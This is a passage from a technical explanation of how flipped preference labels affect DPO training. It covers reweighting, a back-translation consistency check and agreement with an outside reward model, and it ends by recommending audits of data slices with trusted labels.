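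$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)}$$

For p = 0.9, the factor is 3.2 with 20% of labels flipped and 81 with all of them flipped. In theory, reweighting can repair even a complete reversal, because a few labels still favour the better response by chance. This requires clean labels for the affected kind of pair and weights that can differ by kind. The paper's practical weighting network takes only the two responses' implicit rewards as input, so it may not be able to distinguish a harmlessness pair from any other.

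The paper also proposes a substitute for clean labels. The method translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then adjusts the weights so that the model's preference stays the same on the reworded prompt. The paper reports larger improvements at medium and high rates of random flips. But a model that always prefers the harmful response is also consistent, so consistency can't replace clean labels when an error has reversed a whole category.

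An outside reward model can flag a whole category of labels as wrong if it didn't learn the same error. Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO's flip scores with Skywork-Reward-V2's judgements on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs without added flips. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels, and the flip scores predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.78, so a model's own margins contain some of the information that an outside reward model would provide. The paper's win rates also came from Skywork-Reward-V2's judgements, so this agreement doesn't establish that the disputed labels were wrong.

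If a developer worries that a category's labels are reversed, trusted labels are probably most useful for auditing each slice of the data before training.
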